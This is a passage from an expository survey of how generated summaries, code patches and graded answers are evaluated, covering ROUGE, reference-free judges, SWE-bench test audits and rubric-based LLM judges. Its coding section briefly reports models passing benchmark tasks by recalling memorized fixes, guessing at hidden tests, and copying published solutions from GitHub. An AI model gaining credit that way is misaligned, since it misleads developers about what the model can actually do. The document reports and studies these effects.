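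The researchers also compared GPT-3 with three other models. Raters scored GPT-3 highest whether they saw the article (3.76 out of 5) or not (3.72). It came last on ACUs, covering 27% of the reference's facts, compared with 43% for BRIO. Raters who saw the article gave the references 2.94, lower than all four models. So GPT-3 lost ACU points for differing from summaries that raters liked less, but the raters may have favored GPT-3 partly for its length and style. Neither result shows which system chose the better content.

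### Changing the references changes the ranking

If a dataset has one reference per article, its ranking of systems depends partly on who happened to write it. Casola and colleagues estimated by how much. For every article they drew one human summary at random, scored all the systems against these summaries, and ranked them. They repeated this 100 times and computed Kendall's τ between the rankings. Two of the collections, SummEval and DUC2004, consist of news, while GUMSum covers 12 genres. Here are the averages, with ROUGE in its best-match version:

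| Metric | SummEval (20 systems) | GUMSum (4 systems) | DUC2004 (4 systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

A τ of 0.38 means that two rankings order roughly 31% of the pairs of systems differently, even though both are based on summaries written by people. With BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, the figure is 7%. DUC2004 is the exception, perhaps because its summaries have at most 75 characters. The GUMSum and DUC2004 figures are also much less certain than those for SummEval because they are based on only four systems.

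More references made the rankings more stable. On SummEval, ROUGE needed five to ten references per article to become as stable as BERTScore was with one. But stable rankings can still be wrong, and although BLEURT's were the most stable, with a single reference it agreed less closely than ROUGE with human ratings of individual summaries.

Casola and colleagues also had three graduate students rate nine summaries of each of 48 GUMSum texts, five by people and four by language models, without knowing which were which. Claude 3.5 averaged 4.26 out of 5 for relevance and the human writers 4.22. On the models' summaries, the automatic metrics had little or no correlation with the students' ratings, and adding references did not improve it. Adding references had helped on SummEval's systems, which were built between 2017 and 2019. Similarity to human summaries seems to separate bad summaries from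 decent ones, much as BLEU did in training, but to stop being useful once all the summaries are good.

Researchers kept using ROUGE anyway. The same team surveyed summarization papers from 2023 and 2024 conferences and found that 79% used it. When papers used an LLM judge, they gave it no reference 66% of the time.

### Grading without a reference

Human references are expensive, and suitable ones are hard to write for tasks such as conversation. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) gives these as the reasons for developing graders that don't use references. The poor quality of some references is another possible reason to drop them.

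Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) argued against reference-free grading in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*. A summarization model can be viewed as a function θ(x, y) that scores each possible summary y of an article x, plus a search for the highest-scoring y. A reference-free grader M(x, y) takes the same inputs, so searching for the summary that maximizes M turns the grader into a summarizer. By definition, no other system can score higher on M. If another system writes a better summary, it can at most tie and will probably score lower. A reference-based grader avoids this problem because it also uses a human summary, which the system being graded never sees.

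They tested the argument on QuestEval, a metric that generates questions from both the article and the summary and checks whether each text answers the questions from the other. A simple program built summaries by repeatedly adding the article sentence that raised the QuestEval score most. On two datasets, these summaries had higher QuestEval scores than those of every real system, but on one of them their ROUGE scores were among the lowest.

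The researchers next used the program's summaries as references and scored the real systems by similarity to them. These similarity scores correlated at 0.88, on average, with the systems' QuestEval scores. Grading with QuestEval was therefore much like comparing each summary with a single hidden, machine-written reference, and a good summary could lose marks for having different content from that reference.

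A search for translations that score highly on a reference-free metric produced a more obvious failure. The German word "Kater" can mean a tomcat or a hangover. For a sentence about a man who isn't ill but badly hungover, the metric scored "he has only one powerful cat" higher than the correct human translation.

The evidence for harm to summarization is weaker than the argument. Deutsch and colleagues had no human ratings of the optimized summaries and judged them with reference-based metrics. They also criticized QuestEval for scoring nearly all systems above the human references. But both datasets draw on CNN/DailyMail, and the readers in the studies above also rated its references below most systems' summaries. The bias was smaller in a translation metric trained on human ratings, and an earlier study of another translation metric found no sign that the bias had distorted that metric's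 ranking of systems.

The argument applies to any reference-free judge. Without improving the summarizer, a developer can sample a hundred summaries, keep the one the judge scores highest, and get close to the kind of summary that the judge's scores favor. How much this matters depends partly on how good that kind of summary is. The summaries QuestEval favored were collections of copied sentences, whereas modern language models write summaries that readers rate about as highly as those of paid writers. A modern model's scores are therefore a more reasonable standard, but they still can't show when a summarizer has become better than the judge.

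It also depends on whether the judge consistently prefers some good summaries to others. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier audits in which judges were swayed by style and by having written the text themselves, the kind of bias the argument predicts.

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used language models to grade the 1,600 SummEval summaries. Which system wrote a summary accounted for 39.5% of the variation in the largest judge's scores, compared with 26.5% for human experts. Differences in length explained little of this. The judge may have been better at telling good systems from bad ones, or it may have given some systems higher scores for their style. All 16 systems predate modern language models, so the result can't show whether a judge scores models like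 itself higher.

### Agreement with human raters in 2026

SummEval remains the usual test of summary graders. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated each of its summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Narayanan compared six judges from the Qwen2.5 family with both groups. The table shows the correlations for the largest judge, which has 32 billion parameters. For comparison, the second column shows the correlation between one expert and the average of the other two.

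| Criterion | Judge and experts | One expert and the others | Judge and crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.568 | 0.722 | 0.030 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.605 | 0.934 | 0.025 |
| Fluency | 0.433 | 0.794 | 0.028 |
| Relevance | 0.594 | 0.595 | 0.073 |

On relevance, which covers the choice of content, the judge agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another, mostly because the experts agreed less on relevance than on any other criterion. On consistency, which has more definite answers, the judge agreed with the experts much less than they did with one another. The experts had seen each other's scores before their second round of rating, which probably raised their agreement.

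The judge and the experts both hardly agreed with the crowdworkers. The experts' correlations with them ranged from 0.006 to 0.072. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at more than 0.6 with those of the others, so they were not answering at random. But their scores varied with the article and hardly at all with the system that had summarized it. A claim that a judge "agrees with humans" therefore means little unless it specifies which humans.

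Haldar and colleagues compared two newer models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, with the same experts. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.48 and 0.64 for coherence, consistency and relevance. For fluency it was negative, at −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen, which means the judges disagreed with the experts more than they would have by chance. The researchers' rubric may be the cause, because it asked for text without formatting problems and every summary in SummEval is in lowercase. If so, the judges were rejecting fluent summaries because of a requirement that the experts had not applied.

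The judges' internal activity contained better information than their scores. A simple statistical model that used a few dozen features of that activity predicted the experts' fluency ratings with an alpha of 0.56 for Gemma and 0.60 for Qwen. The model was trained on other ratings by the same experts, so it could also learn how they used the scale. For Gemma's consistency scores, using the model lowered alpha from 0.64 to 0.56.

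Results on other material are mixed. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) compared 14 automatic metrics on seven datasets from five domains. Graders based on language models did best on fluency and coherence, while older specialized metrics held up well for factual accuracy in news. For literature surveys, a longer kind of summary, *DeepSurvey* (2026) reports that an LLM judge agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with one another, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 against 0.70. (Kappa, like alpha, corrects for chance.)

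The two SummEval studies used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the strongest judges of 2026 may do better. SummEval is also a fairly easy test, because its older systems made many mistakes that both a judge and an expert can easily see. Two good summaries that differ only in what they include are much harder to grade. The annotators who compared the freelancers' summaries with Instruct Davinci's saw pairs closer to this kind and barely agreed, so there is almost no human consensus for a judge to match.

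## Code: running tests in place of comparing text

Programs are easier to grade than summaries. Careful readers may never agree on which of two good summaries is better, but a computer can run a program and check the results. Tests can therefore accept solutions that nobody thought of in advance, provided the tests check what the task asked for and nothing more.

### Two correct programs can share almost no text

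Early research on code generation mostly compared each program with a reference solution, by exact matching or with BLEU. Suppose the task is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to n, and the reference is this Python code:

```
total = 0
for i in range(1, n + 1):
    total += i
return total
```

Another programmer might write `return n * (n + 1) // 2`, which gives the same result for every positive n but shares little text with the reference. A third might copy the reference but write `range(1, n)`. Python's `range` stops before its second number, so this version leaves out n and returns the wrong total. Similarity scoring would still rank it above the correct one-line version.

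Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, checked whether this happens in practice. Their paper introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They computed BLEU scores for a 12-billion-parameter Codex model's answers to HumanEval. The scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones, so a higher BLEU score might not mean that a model writes more working code. They graded the programs by running tests instead, as software developers do with one another's work.

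Recent benchmarks show that correct solutions can differ greatly. *DDBench* (2026), which covers bugs in distributed systems, compared 204 passing patches (sets of changes to existing code) with the original developers' fixes. Of these patches, 44 had no line in common with the developers' fix. Among 155 others that the researchers could analyze, only 53 closely resembled it. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports similarity scores of about 0.1 between the original change and passing solutions to refactoring tasks, which involve reorganizing code.

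### pass@k

A model may fail a programming problem on one attempt and solve it on the next. The measure *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. Generating exactly k programs and checking whether one of them passes gives an unstable estimate. Chen, Tworek and their co-authors instead generate a larger number n, count the c programs that pass, and calculate:

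pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs that contain only failures. A benchmark score is the average of pass@k over all problems.

Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a problem and 3 of them pass. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5, there are 252 possible groups of five programs, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.92. Treating 30% as the true success rate and computing 1 − 0.7^5 underestimates pass@5 on average, and here it gives 0.83.

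Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt per problem (pass@1) and 70.2% with 100 (pass@100). The best temperature depended on the number of attempts. For one smaller version of Codex, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the programs more varied, which helps with many attempts because only one program has to work.

Pass@k rewards variety only when it helps a model find its first correct program. A model that writes the same program every time gains nothing from extra attempts, which is one reason pass@k at large k can fall after reinforcement learning even as pass@1 rises. But ten different correct programs score the same as one correct program repeated ten times.

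Pass@k also needs a yes-or-no verdict on each output, so *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as unsuitable for tasks such as writing comments on code, where many outputs are valid. For programs, the verdict comes from the tests, so pass@k can only be as accurate as the tests.

### Tests written to confirm one fix

The HumanEval problems are short functions, and their tests exist only for grading. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real repairs to 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), each task comes from an issue (a bug report or request on a project's page) and the pull request (a proposed change to the code) that resolved it. The model gets the issue text and the code from before the repair, and writes a patch without seeing the tests.

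The benchmark then runs two groups of tests, and a patch must pass both. Tests in the first group come from the pull request and fail on the old code, so a patch that passes them should have resolved the issue. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the repair, and they check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

The developers wrote the first group of tests to confirm that their own fix worked, and they had no reason to allow for others. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user reports that a function ignores its `copy` setting. A patch can pass only if it makes the function issue a warning with one exact wording, including the version in which the setting will be removed. The developers chose that wording in the pull request discussion, which the model can't see.

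*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the behavior a task requires (P), the behavior of the original fix (G) and the behavior the tests check (T). The original fix does everything in P but also makes choices the task left open, such as names and messages, so G is larger than P. Ideally, T would equal P. If T omits part of P, the tests are *weak*, and some wrong patches pass. If T includes something from G that isn't in P, the tests are *overspecified*, and some correct patches fail. A single task can have both faults. Yao and colleagues assume that T always lies within P, which suits their study of weak tests but isn't true of the scikit-learn task.

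In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three people rating each task. At least one of the three thought the tests might reject valid solutions in 61.1% of the tasks, and 38.3% had an unclear description. A single objection was enough to remove a task, so OpenAI expected to lose some good ones. It kept 500 tasks as SWE-bench Verified, on which GPT-4o scored 33.2%, up from 16% on the original benchmark. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

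### The 2026 audits

The screening missed a good deal. By early 2026, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified had reached about 80% and were rising slowly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found material flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them:

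- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced details of one particular implementation.
- In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't mention.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

One overly strict test comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for one of pylint's components to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports a function by that name, but the name doesn't appear in the issue. A patch that reads type hints perfectly but calls its function something else therefore fails before any test of its behavior runs.

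In a task from sympy, a mathematics library, the original pull request fixed three issues with one function, but the benchmark's description covers only one. Models often made that fix and then failed tests for the other two.

The 59.4% is a share of only the tasks that a strong model had trouble with. It amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, which is still enough to make small differences between high scores hard to interpret. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks and adds written requirements to each issue.

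The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a similar audit of the benchmark. An automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined these tasks in their original software environments, and a researcher made the final decision on each, judging 200 broken (27.4% of all tasks). Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task, and this second review found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation about five months after making it.

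Some of these tasks had overly strict tests. Others had descriptions that omitted requirements or pointed toward the wrong behavior, or tests that an incomplete fix could pass.

### Detecting overspecified tests

An audit by engineers is too expensive to repeat for every benchmark, and overspecified tests are harder to detect automatically than weak ones. A single wrong patch that passes is enough to expose a weak test, but a patch that fails may be wrong, so its failure alone doesn't prove that the test is overspecified.

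In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (November 2026), Aggarwal and Hu had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judge the tests by reading them. They asked the models to imagine competent developers who know the project and the task description but haven't seen the tests or the original fix. The models then had to decide whether, if each developer wrote a correct fix, all the fixes would pass the tests.

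Each judge lists what the tests require and marks each requirement as settled or left open by the description. For each open requirement, it tries to describe a reasonable fix that would fail. It gives the task a score from 1 to 4. A score of 1 or 2 means every reasonable correct fix would pass. A 3 means the tests require one of several valid results, such as an exact message. A 4 means they depend on how the author wrote the fix. The study counts a task as overspecified only if both judges give it at least a 3.

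One such task concerns Django, a framework for building websites. Its date-selection widget crashes when someone submits an extremely large year, and the task described in the issue is to stop the crash. The test requires the widget to return exactly "0-0-0". A fix that returns the submitted values also stops the crash and matches how the widget already handles other invalid dates, but it fails the test.

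#### Validation and prevalence

Aggarwal and Hu tested the judges on tasks already known to be overspecified or sound. The overspecified examples came from OpenAI's 2024 annotations and from another team's repairs to SWE-bench Pro. The sound examples were Verified tasks that all three annotators had approved and that at least 90% of the top 30 submissions had solved, with different patches. On 206 tasks not used to develop the instructions, the judges caught 100 of the 112 overspecified ones (89%) and wrongly flagged 4 of the 94 sound ones (4%). GPT-6.1 Sol alone would have flagged 18% of the sound tasks, so requiring the judges to agree greatly reduced false flags.

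Even the four false flags have some basis, because in each one both judges named a specific choice that the description left open, such as the order of a list. Almost every submission happened to make the choice that the test expected. The validation covered only clear cases, so the judges' accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown.

The judges then flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 Pro tasks (35%). The Pro figure is less certain because the researchers had no Pro tasks they knew to be sound. It is also higher than OpenAI's estimate of about 30%, even though that estimate included other kinds of fault. One reason may be that the judges flag a task if any reasonable fix would fail its tests, even if most developers would make the choice that passes.

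On average, the top 30 Verified submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks tend to be harder, but that doesn't explain the whole gap, because even among tasks that annotators estimated would take less than 15 minutes, the submissions solved 41% of the flagged ones and 93% of the others.

#### Loosening the tests

A low success rate doesn't prove that the failed patches were correct. Aggarwal and Hu therefore collected 2,186 patches from the top 30 submissions, covering 108 flagged tasks, that had failed only tests from the first group, which are meant to confirm the fix. Claude Opus 5.5 then edited the tests, with instructions to loosen only requirements that the description left open. It saw the judges' explanations and the original fix but not the failed patches. The researchers accepted an edited test only if the unrepaired code still failed it and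 the original fix and the patches that had passed before still passed it.

Under these tests, 1,331 of the 2,186 patches (61%) passed. According to the issue in one task, pylint should stop storing data in its own folder and follow a standard that puts such data in `~/.local/share`. The original test requires the cache folder instead. All of the top 30 submissions had failed that test but passed the loosened version.

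Looser tests let more patches through whether or not the originals were too strict, so the researchers ran a control on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, with 417 failed patches. In one version, the model had to loosen a requirement even though its instructions said the tests were fine. In the other, it saw no findings from the judges and could leave the tests unchanged. The researchers also ran this second version on the flagged tasks.

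| Tasks | Instructions to the model | Tasks with loosened tests | Failed patches that then passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 flagged | Loosen what the judges found, or decline | 93 | 61% |
| 108 flagged | Loosen if necessary, without the judges' findings | 82 | 49% |
| 79 unflagged | Must loosen one requirement | 76 | 29% |
| 79 unflagged | Loosen if necessary, without the judges' findings | 0 | 0% |

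Most of the 29% came from five tasks, which supplied 96 of the 120 passing patches. In four of the five, the patches the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one. The model had removed a legitimate requirement in those four tasks, and wrong patches passed.

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks because the model that declined to loosen the tests was also one of the two judges, so it was partly repeating its own verdict. The forced control doesn't have this problem, and the difference between 61% and 29% is still large, though its 95% confidence interval is 14 to 50 percentage points.

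If all the newly passing patches on flagged tasks counted as correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 of the 500 tasks, and 28 of them would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as upper bounds because their checks catch a loosened test that is still too strict for known good patches, but not one that has become too loose. The new pylint test, for example, would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, a location the issue does not support. Some of the 1,331 patches may therefore be wrong in the part that the original test checked, and the researchers inspected only a few.

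### Adding the missing requirement

The other way to repair an overspecified task is to keep the test and tell the model what the test requires. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) did this for SWE-bench Pro in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, 141 of them mainly because the tests required something that the instructions didn't state. About half of the 480 had faults in the grading software or its set-up. For each repair that followed from a confirmed audit finding, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task or the fix wrote a solution from the new instructions. The repair counted only if this solution passed.

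One task is to write a program that lists the applications installed on a Mac. If the program can't read an application's name, the original instructions seemed to call for its folder name, "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". No system had solved the task with those instructions. After they were changed to require removing ".app", all five systems in a later comparison solved it.

After the repairs, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, so many of the earlier failures on SWE-bench Pro came from faults in the benchmark, though the newer models are also stronger. The repaired tasks are fairer partly because they accept fewer answers. For example, "Sample.app" was a reasonable answer to the old instructions but is wrong under the new ones. Stating the missing detail works when it is a name or a format. When a test depended on how the original author had written the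 fix, stating the requirement would have given away the solution, so the engineers dropped the task.

### Weak tests

Weak tests inflate scores. Some wrong patches pass SWE-bench because it runs only part of a project's tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that 7.8% of the patches from three tools counted as correct but failed the developers' full test suite.

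In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote new tests for SWE-bench Verified. A language model first added tests for code that the existing ones didn't reach. It then wrote patches that were plausible but wrong, found those that still passed, and added tests to reject them. The top 30 submissions had produced 11,041 passing patches, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). The leading submission's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

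In one Django task, the original fix converts a database password to text before passing it on. The existing test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Those patches fail the new test, which uses passwords that aren't text. The issue, at least as Yu and colleagues summarize it, doesn't mention such passwords, so a reader could reasonably call the old test weak or the new one overspecified.

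Strengthening the tests created some overspecified ones. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 new test sets by hand and found that 53 enforced details of the original fix, although the method included a step to prevent this. They corrected these sets before computing the results above.

Yao and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by starting from the task description. In their method, an AI agent lists the task's requirements, looks for any that a passing patch may violate, and writes a test for each. It keeps a test only if the original fix passes it. A second agent then discards tests that are stricter than the description.

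By this standard, 1,545 of 4,487 passing solutions from recent models (34.4%) were wrong. The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose creators wrote their tests from scratch to avoid this weakness. SWE-ABS's figure for SWE-bench Verified is much higher than 7.6%, but the two studies examined patches by different models, so the gap may not be due only to their methods.

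The two kinds of error can offset each other in a total score. Yu and colleagues' tests lowered the top 30 Verified scores by 14.56 percentage points on average. Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests would raise the scores of a largely similar group by a median of 9 points. The errors fall mostly on different patches, so a submission's total could be about right even if the benchmark had misjudged many of its solutions.

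### What maintainers would accept

The maintainers who decide which changes a project accepts may reject a patch even if it does everything the issue asks for. In a study published in March 2026, four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models for SWE-bench Verified tasks, along with 47 of the original human fixes. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human fixes, all of which the projects had once accepted, so the researchers divided the models' approval rates by 0.68. A rate of 34%, for example, became 50%.

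Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were about 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers' decisions than under the tests. Some patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or didn't follow the project's conventions.

The models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can revise a pull request after criticism. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and the researchers don't claim that models can't write acceptable code. Still, the result shows that the solutions that pass the tests are not the same as the solutions good enough to merge.

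The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They would have accepted a failed patch for only one of these issues, which seems hard to reconcile with overspecified tests in 23% of the benchmark. But the sample is small, and a maintainer may reject a correct patch because of its style, so the low approval rate doesn't show that the failed patches were incorrect.

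Newer benchmarks try to grade by the maintainers' standard. In *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, open-source maintainers write criteria for whether a change is fit to merge. A solution that fails an essential criterion gets zero, and other solutions get a weighted score. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%. The tasks differ from those in SWE-bench Pro V2, so the stricter standard isn't the only reason the score is much lower.

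### Why strict tests reward memory

Suppose a fix needs a new function, the issue doesn't name it, and a test requires the name used in the original fix. If ten names are equally sensible, a model that has never seen the fix has a one-in-ten chance of passing, while a model that remembers it passes every time. Both would pass a test that checked only behavior. The overspecified test gives the second model a higher score for the same programming skill.

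SWE-bench's issues and fixes are public, and many are probably in models' training data. OpenAI's February audit found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One requires a new Django setting called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1, and a guess that hidden tests would check the new behavior. With suitable prompts, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce parts of original fixes, sometimes word for word.

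Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated how common such memorization is. Experts revealed each Verified issue to a model in small pieces, without the code, and noted when the model supplied details it had not been given. Every model tested showed clear signs of memorization on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled actual content of the fix or the tests on more than 18%.

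The researchers then disguised the projects by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, and rearranging the code without changing its behavior. Four models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. On issues from after the models' release, the same changes made the models work longer but didn't lower their scores, so the disguise alone doesn't explain the fall. The experiment can't distinguish memory of a particular fix from general familiarity with a project, though only memory of the fix would supply an arbitrary name that a test requires.

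A model with internet access can copy a published solution without having memorized it. While preparing SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the original solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

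## LLM judges given a model answer or a rubric

Developers can't test an essay or a legal argument by running it, as they can with a program, so they often give an LLM judge a reference answer or a rubric to guide its grading.

### How the two set-ups work

A reference-guided judge receives the task, the reference answer, the output and marking instructions. Its verdict, such as a number of marks, becomes the score. The judge can be instructed to check whether the output agrees with the reference, which suits questions with one right result. It can also be instructed to decide whether the output is as good as the reference, even if their content is quite different.

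If no reference exists, the judge can first answer the question itself and use that answer as the reference. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that this helped judges catch wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly. But when judges got the question wrong, they penalized correct outputs that disagreed with their answer.

With a rubric, the judge decides separately whether the output meets each criterion. For criterion j, the verdict z_j is 1 if the output meets it and 0 if not, and the weight w_j is negative if the criterion describes a fault. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) combines the verdicts in a weighted sum, divided by the total of the positive weights:

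r = (Σ_j w_j × z_j) / (Σ of all positive w_j)

Suppose a rubric for summaries of the factory-closure article gives 5 points for reporting the closure, 3 for the lost jobs and 2 for the owner's debts, and takes off 4 for any claim that isn't in the article. A summary with the closure, the debts and an invented quotation scores (5 + 2 − 4)/10, or 0.3. An accurate summary with the closure, the jobs and the union's protest scores 0.8. The protest earns nothing, even if readers would rather know about it than about the debts.

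*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses another version of the formula, which also gives credit for each fault an output avoids and divides by the sum of the weights' absolute values. The two summaries would then score 0.5 and 0.86. The choice of formula makes no difference to GRPO, because it changes all the gaps between scores for the same prompt by the same factor, and GRPO rescales those gaps anyway.

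### How a reference changes the marks

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) measured how much LLM judges rely on a reference. They used 1,151 questions from British school exams and university textbooks, all answered by GPT-3.5. Three people marked each answer, and their majority verdict served as the correct mark.

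Five language models then marked the same answers without a solution, with the official solution, and with a deliberately false one. A model produced the false solutions by altering the official result, for example by doubling it, changing its sign or shifting it by a factor of ten. The table shows each judge's average error as a share of the marks available.

| Judge | No solution | Official solution | False solution |
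|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |

The official solutions helped every judge, but no judge did as well as the individual human markers, whose average error was 0.051. Every judge did much worse with a false solution than with no solution, though the judges could still tell better answers from worse ones to some extent. Gemini's rank correlation with the human marks was 0.845 without a solution and 0.744 with a false one.

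The official solutions helped mainly with wrong answers. On the 652 answers that deserved full marks, the error of the five judges' average mark was 0.079 without a solution and 0.084 with the official one. Yeadon and colleagues also counted the cases in which all five judges contradicted the human markers. With the official solutions, the number of answers worth no marks that received full marks fell from 13 to 2. The number of fully correct answers that received zero rose from 9 to 12, though an increase of three is too small to prove much by itself. The correct answers that judges rejected included rough estimates, explanations in unexpected wording, and a result of 9.361 yards where the answer key had 9.4.

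False solutions harmed the grading of correct answers far more. The judges' errors on the 652 answers rose to between 0.29 and 0.60, and all five judges gave zero to five fully correct answers to questions worth several marks. The judges could have checked the physics in these answers but followed the reference instead.

The judges' marking prompt included instructions to credit a clearly correct alternative method, but also to be strict and not to add their own criteria. Judges with milder instructions might therefore defer less.

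#### A correct answer by another route

In physics, a correct answer that uses a different method usually reaches the same number as the official solution, so a judge can compare the results and ignore the method. This fails if the official solution is wrong. In an open-ended task, there may be no shared result to compare even when the reference is good. If the reference compares time to a river and the output compares it to a glacier, the judge must decide without the reference whether the difference is a fault.

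The physics results suggest that judges will sometimes treat such a difference as a fault. This is an extrapolation, since the study tested altered results rather than alternative good answers. A judge may accept a different metaphor even if it would reject a different answer to a sum. The risk seems greatest for tasks between these extremes, such as legal analysis or diagnosis, where some differences are mistakes and others are legitimate.

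In the same study, guidance did little to bring the judges' ranking of essays closer to the human one. Five human markers hardly agreed on how to rank 55 scripts of short physics essays, with an average rank correlation of 0.054. The correlation between the five judges' average marks and the human average was 0.088 without guidance and −0.044 with a marking scheme. Also showing the judges five sample scripts with marks cut their average error from 13.4 to 3.2 points out of 100, because they learned what marks people usually give. They still didn't learn which essays people thought were better, and the correlation was only 0.034.

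### Loosening the reference

One remedy is to tell the judge that the reference is not the only good answer. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) does this for German law exams, in which students apply the law to a set of facts and can often defend more than one conclusion. The judge receives a reference solution and awards up to 100 points on ten dimensions. It is instructed to give comparable points to "defensible alternative solutions" that fit the facts and are soundly reasoned. It is also instructed to grade later steps as if the student's earlier conclusions were right, so that students don't lose points repeatedly for one early departure from the reference.

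Parts of the rubric still favor solutions that resemble the reference. Ten points are for emphasis, and a solution earns all ten only if its focus matches the reference and the cues in the task. A student who reasonably focuses on another issue could lose some of these points.

For 45 solutions, the judge's marks had a correlation of 0.76 with the average of three human reviewers' marks. They differed from that average by a mean of 10.8 points, while the highest and lowest human marks for the same solution were typically 23.9 points apart. The judge didn't seem to reward copying the reference's wording, since it was harsher than the reviewers on solutions that shared many words with the reference.

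The remaining disagreements were mostly about presentation, or about conclusions reached by different reasoning from the reference's. The instruction to credit alternatives therefore didn't fully solve the problem, though we can't tell from these figures how much it helped. The reviewers also used the reference-based rubric, so they may have shared some of the judge's bias toward the reference's content.

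Another remedy is to use the reference only as a standard of quality. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, train AI agents that search the web and write reports. For each open-ended task, a language model writes a reference report and a weighted rubric covering instruction following, comprehensiveness, readability and insight. The judge reads both reports and gives each a separate mark from 0 to 10 on every criterion. If J(c) is the weighted total for the new report and J(r) the total for the reference, both on a scale from 0 to 1, then:

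Score = J(c) / (J(c) + J(r))

A report with completely different content from the reference can score 0.5 if it meets the criteria equally well. If the new report gets 0.72 and the reference gets 0.80, the score is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.80), or 0.47. In training, the score determines which of five reward levels the report gets. A score of 0.5 or more earns the full reward, 0.47 earns half, and anything below 0.425 earns nothing.

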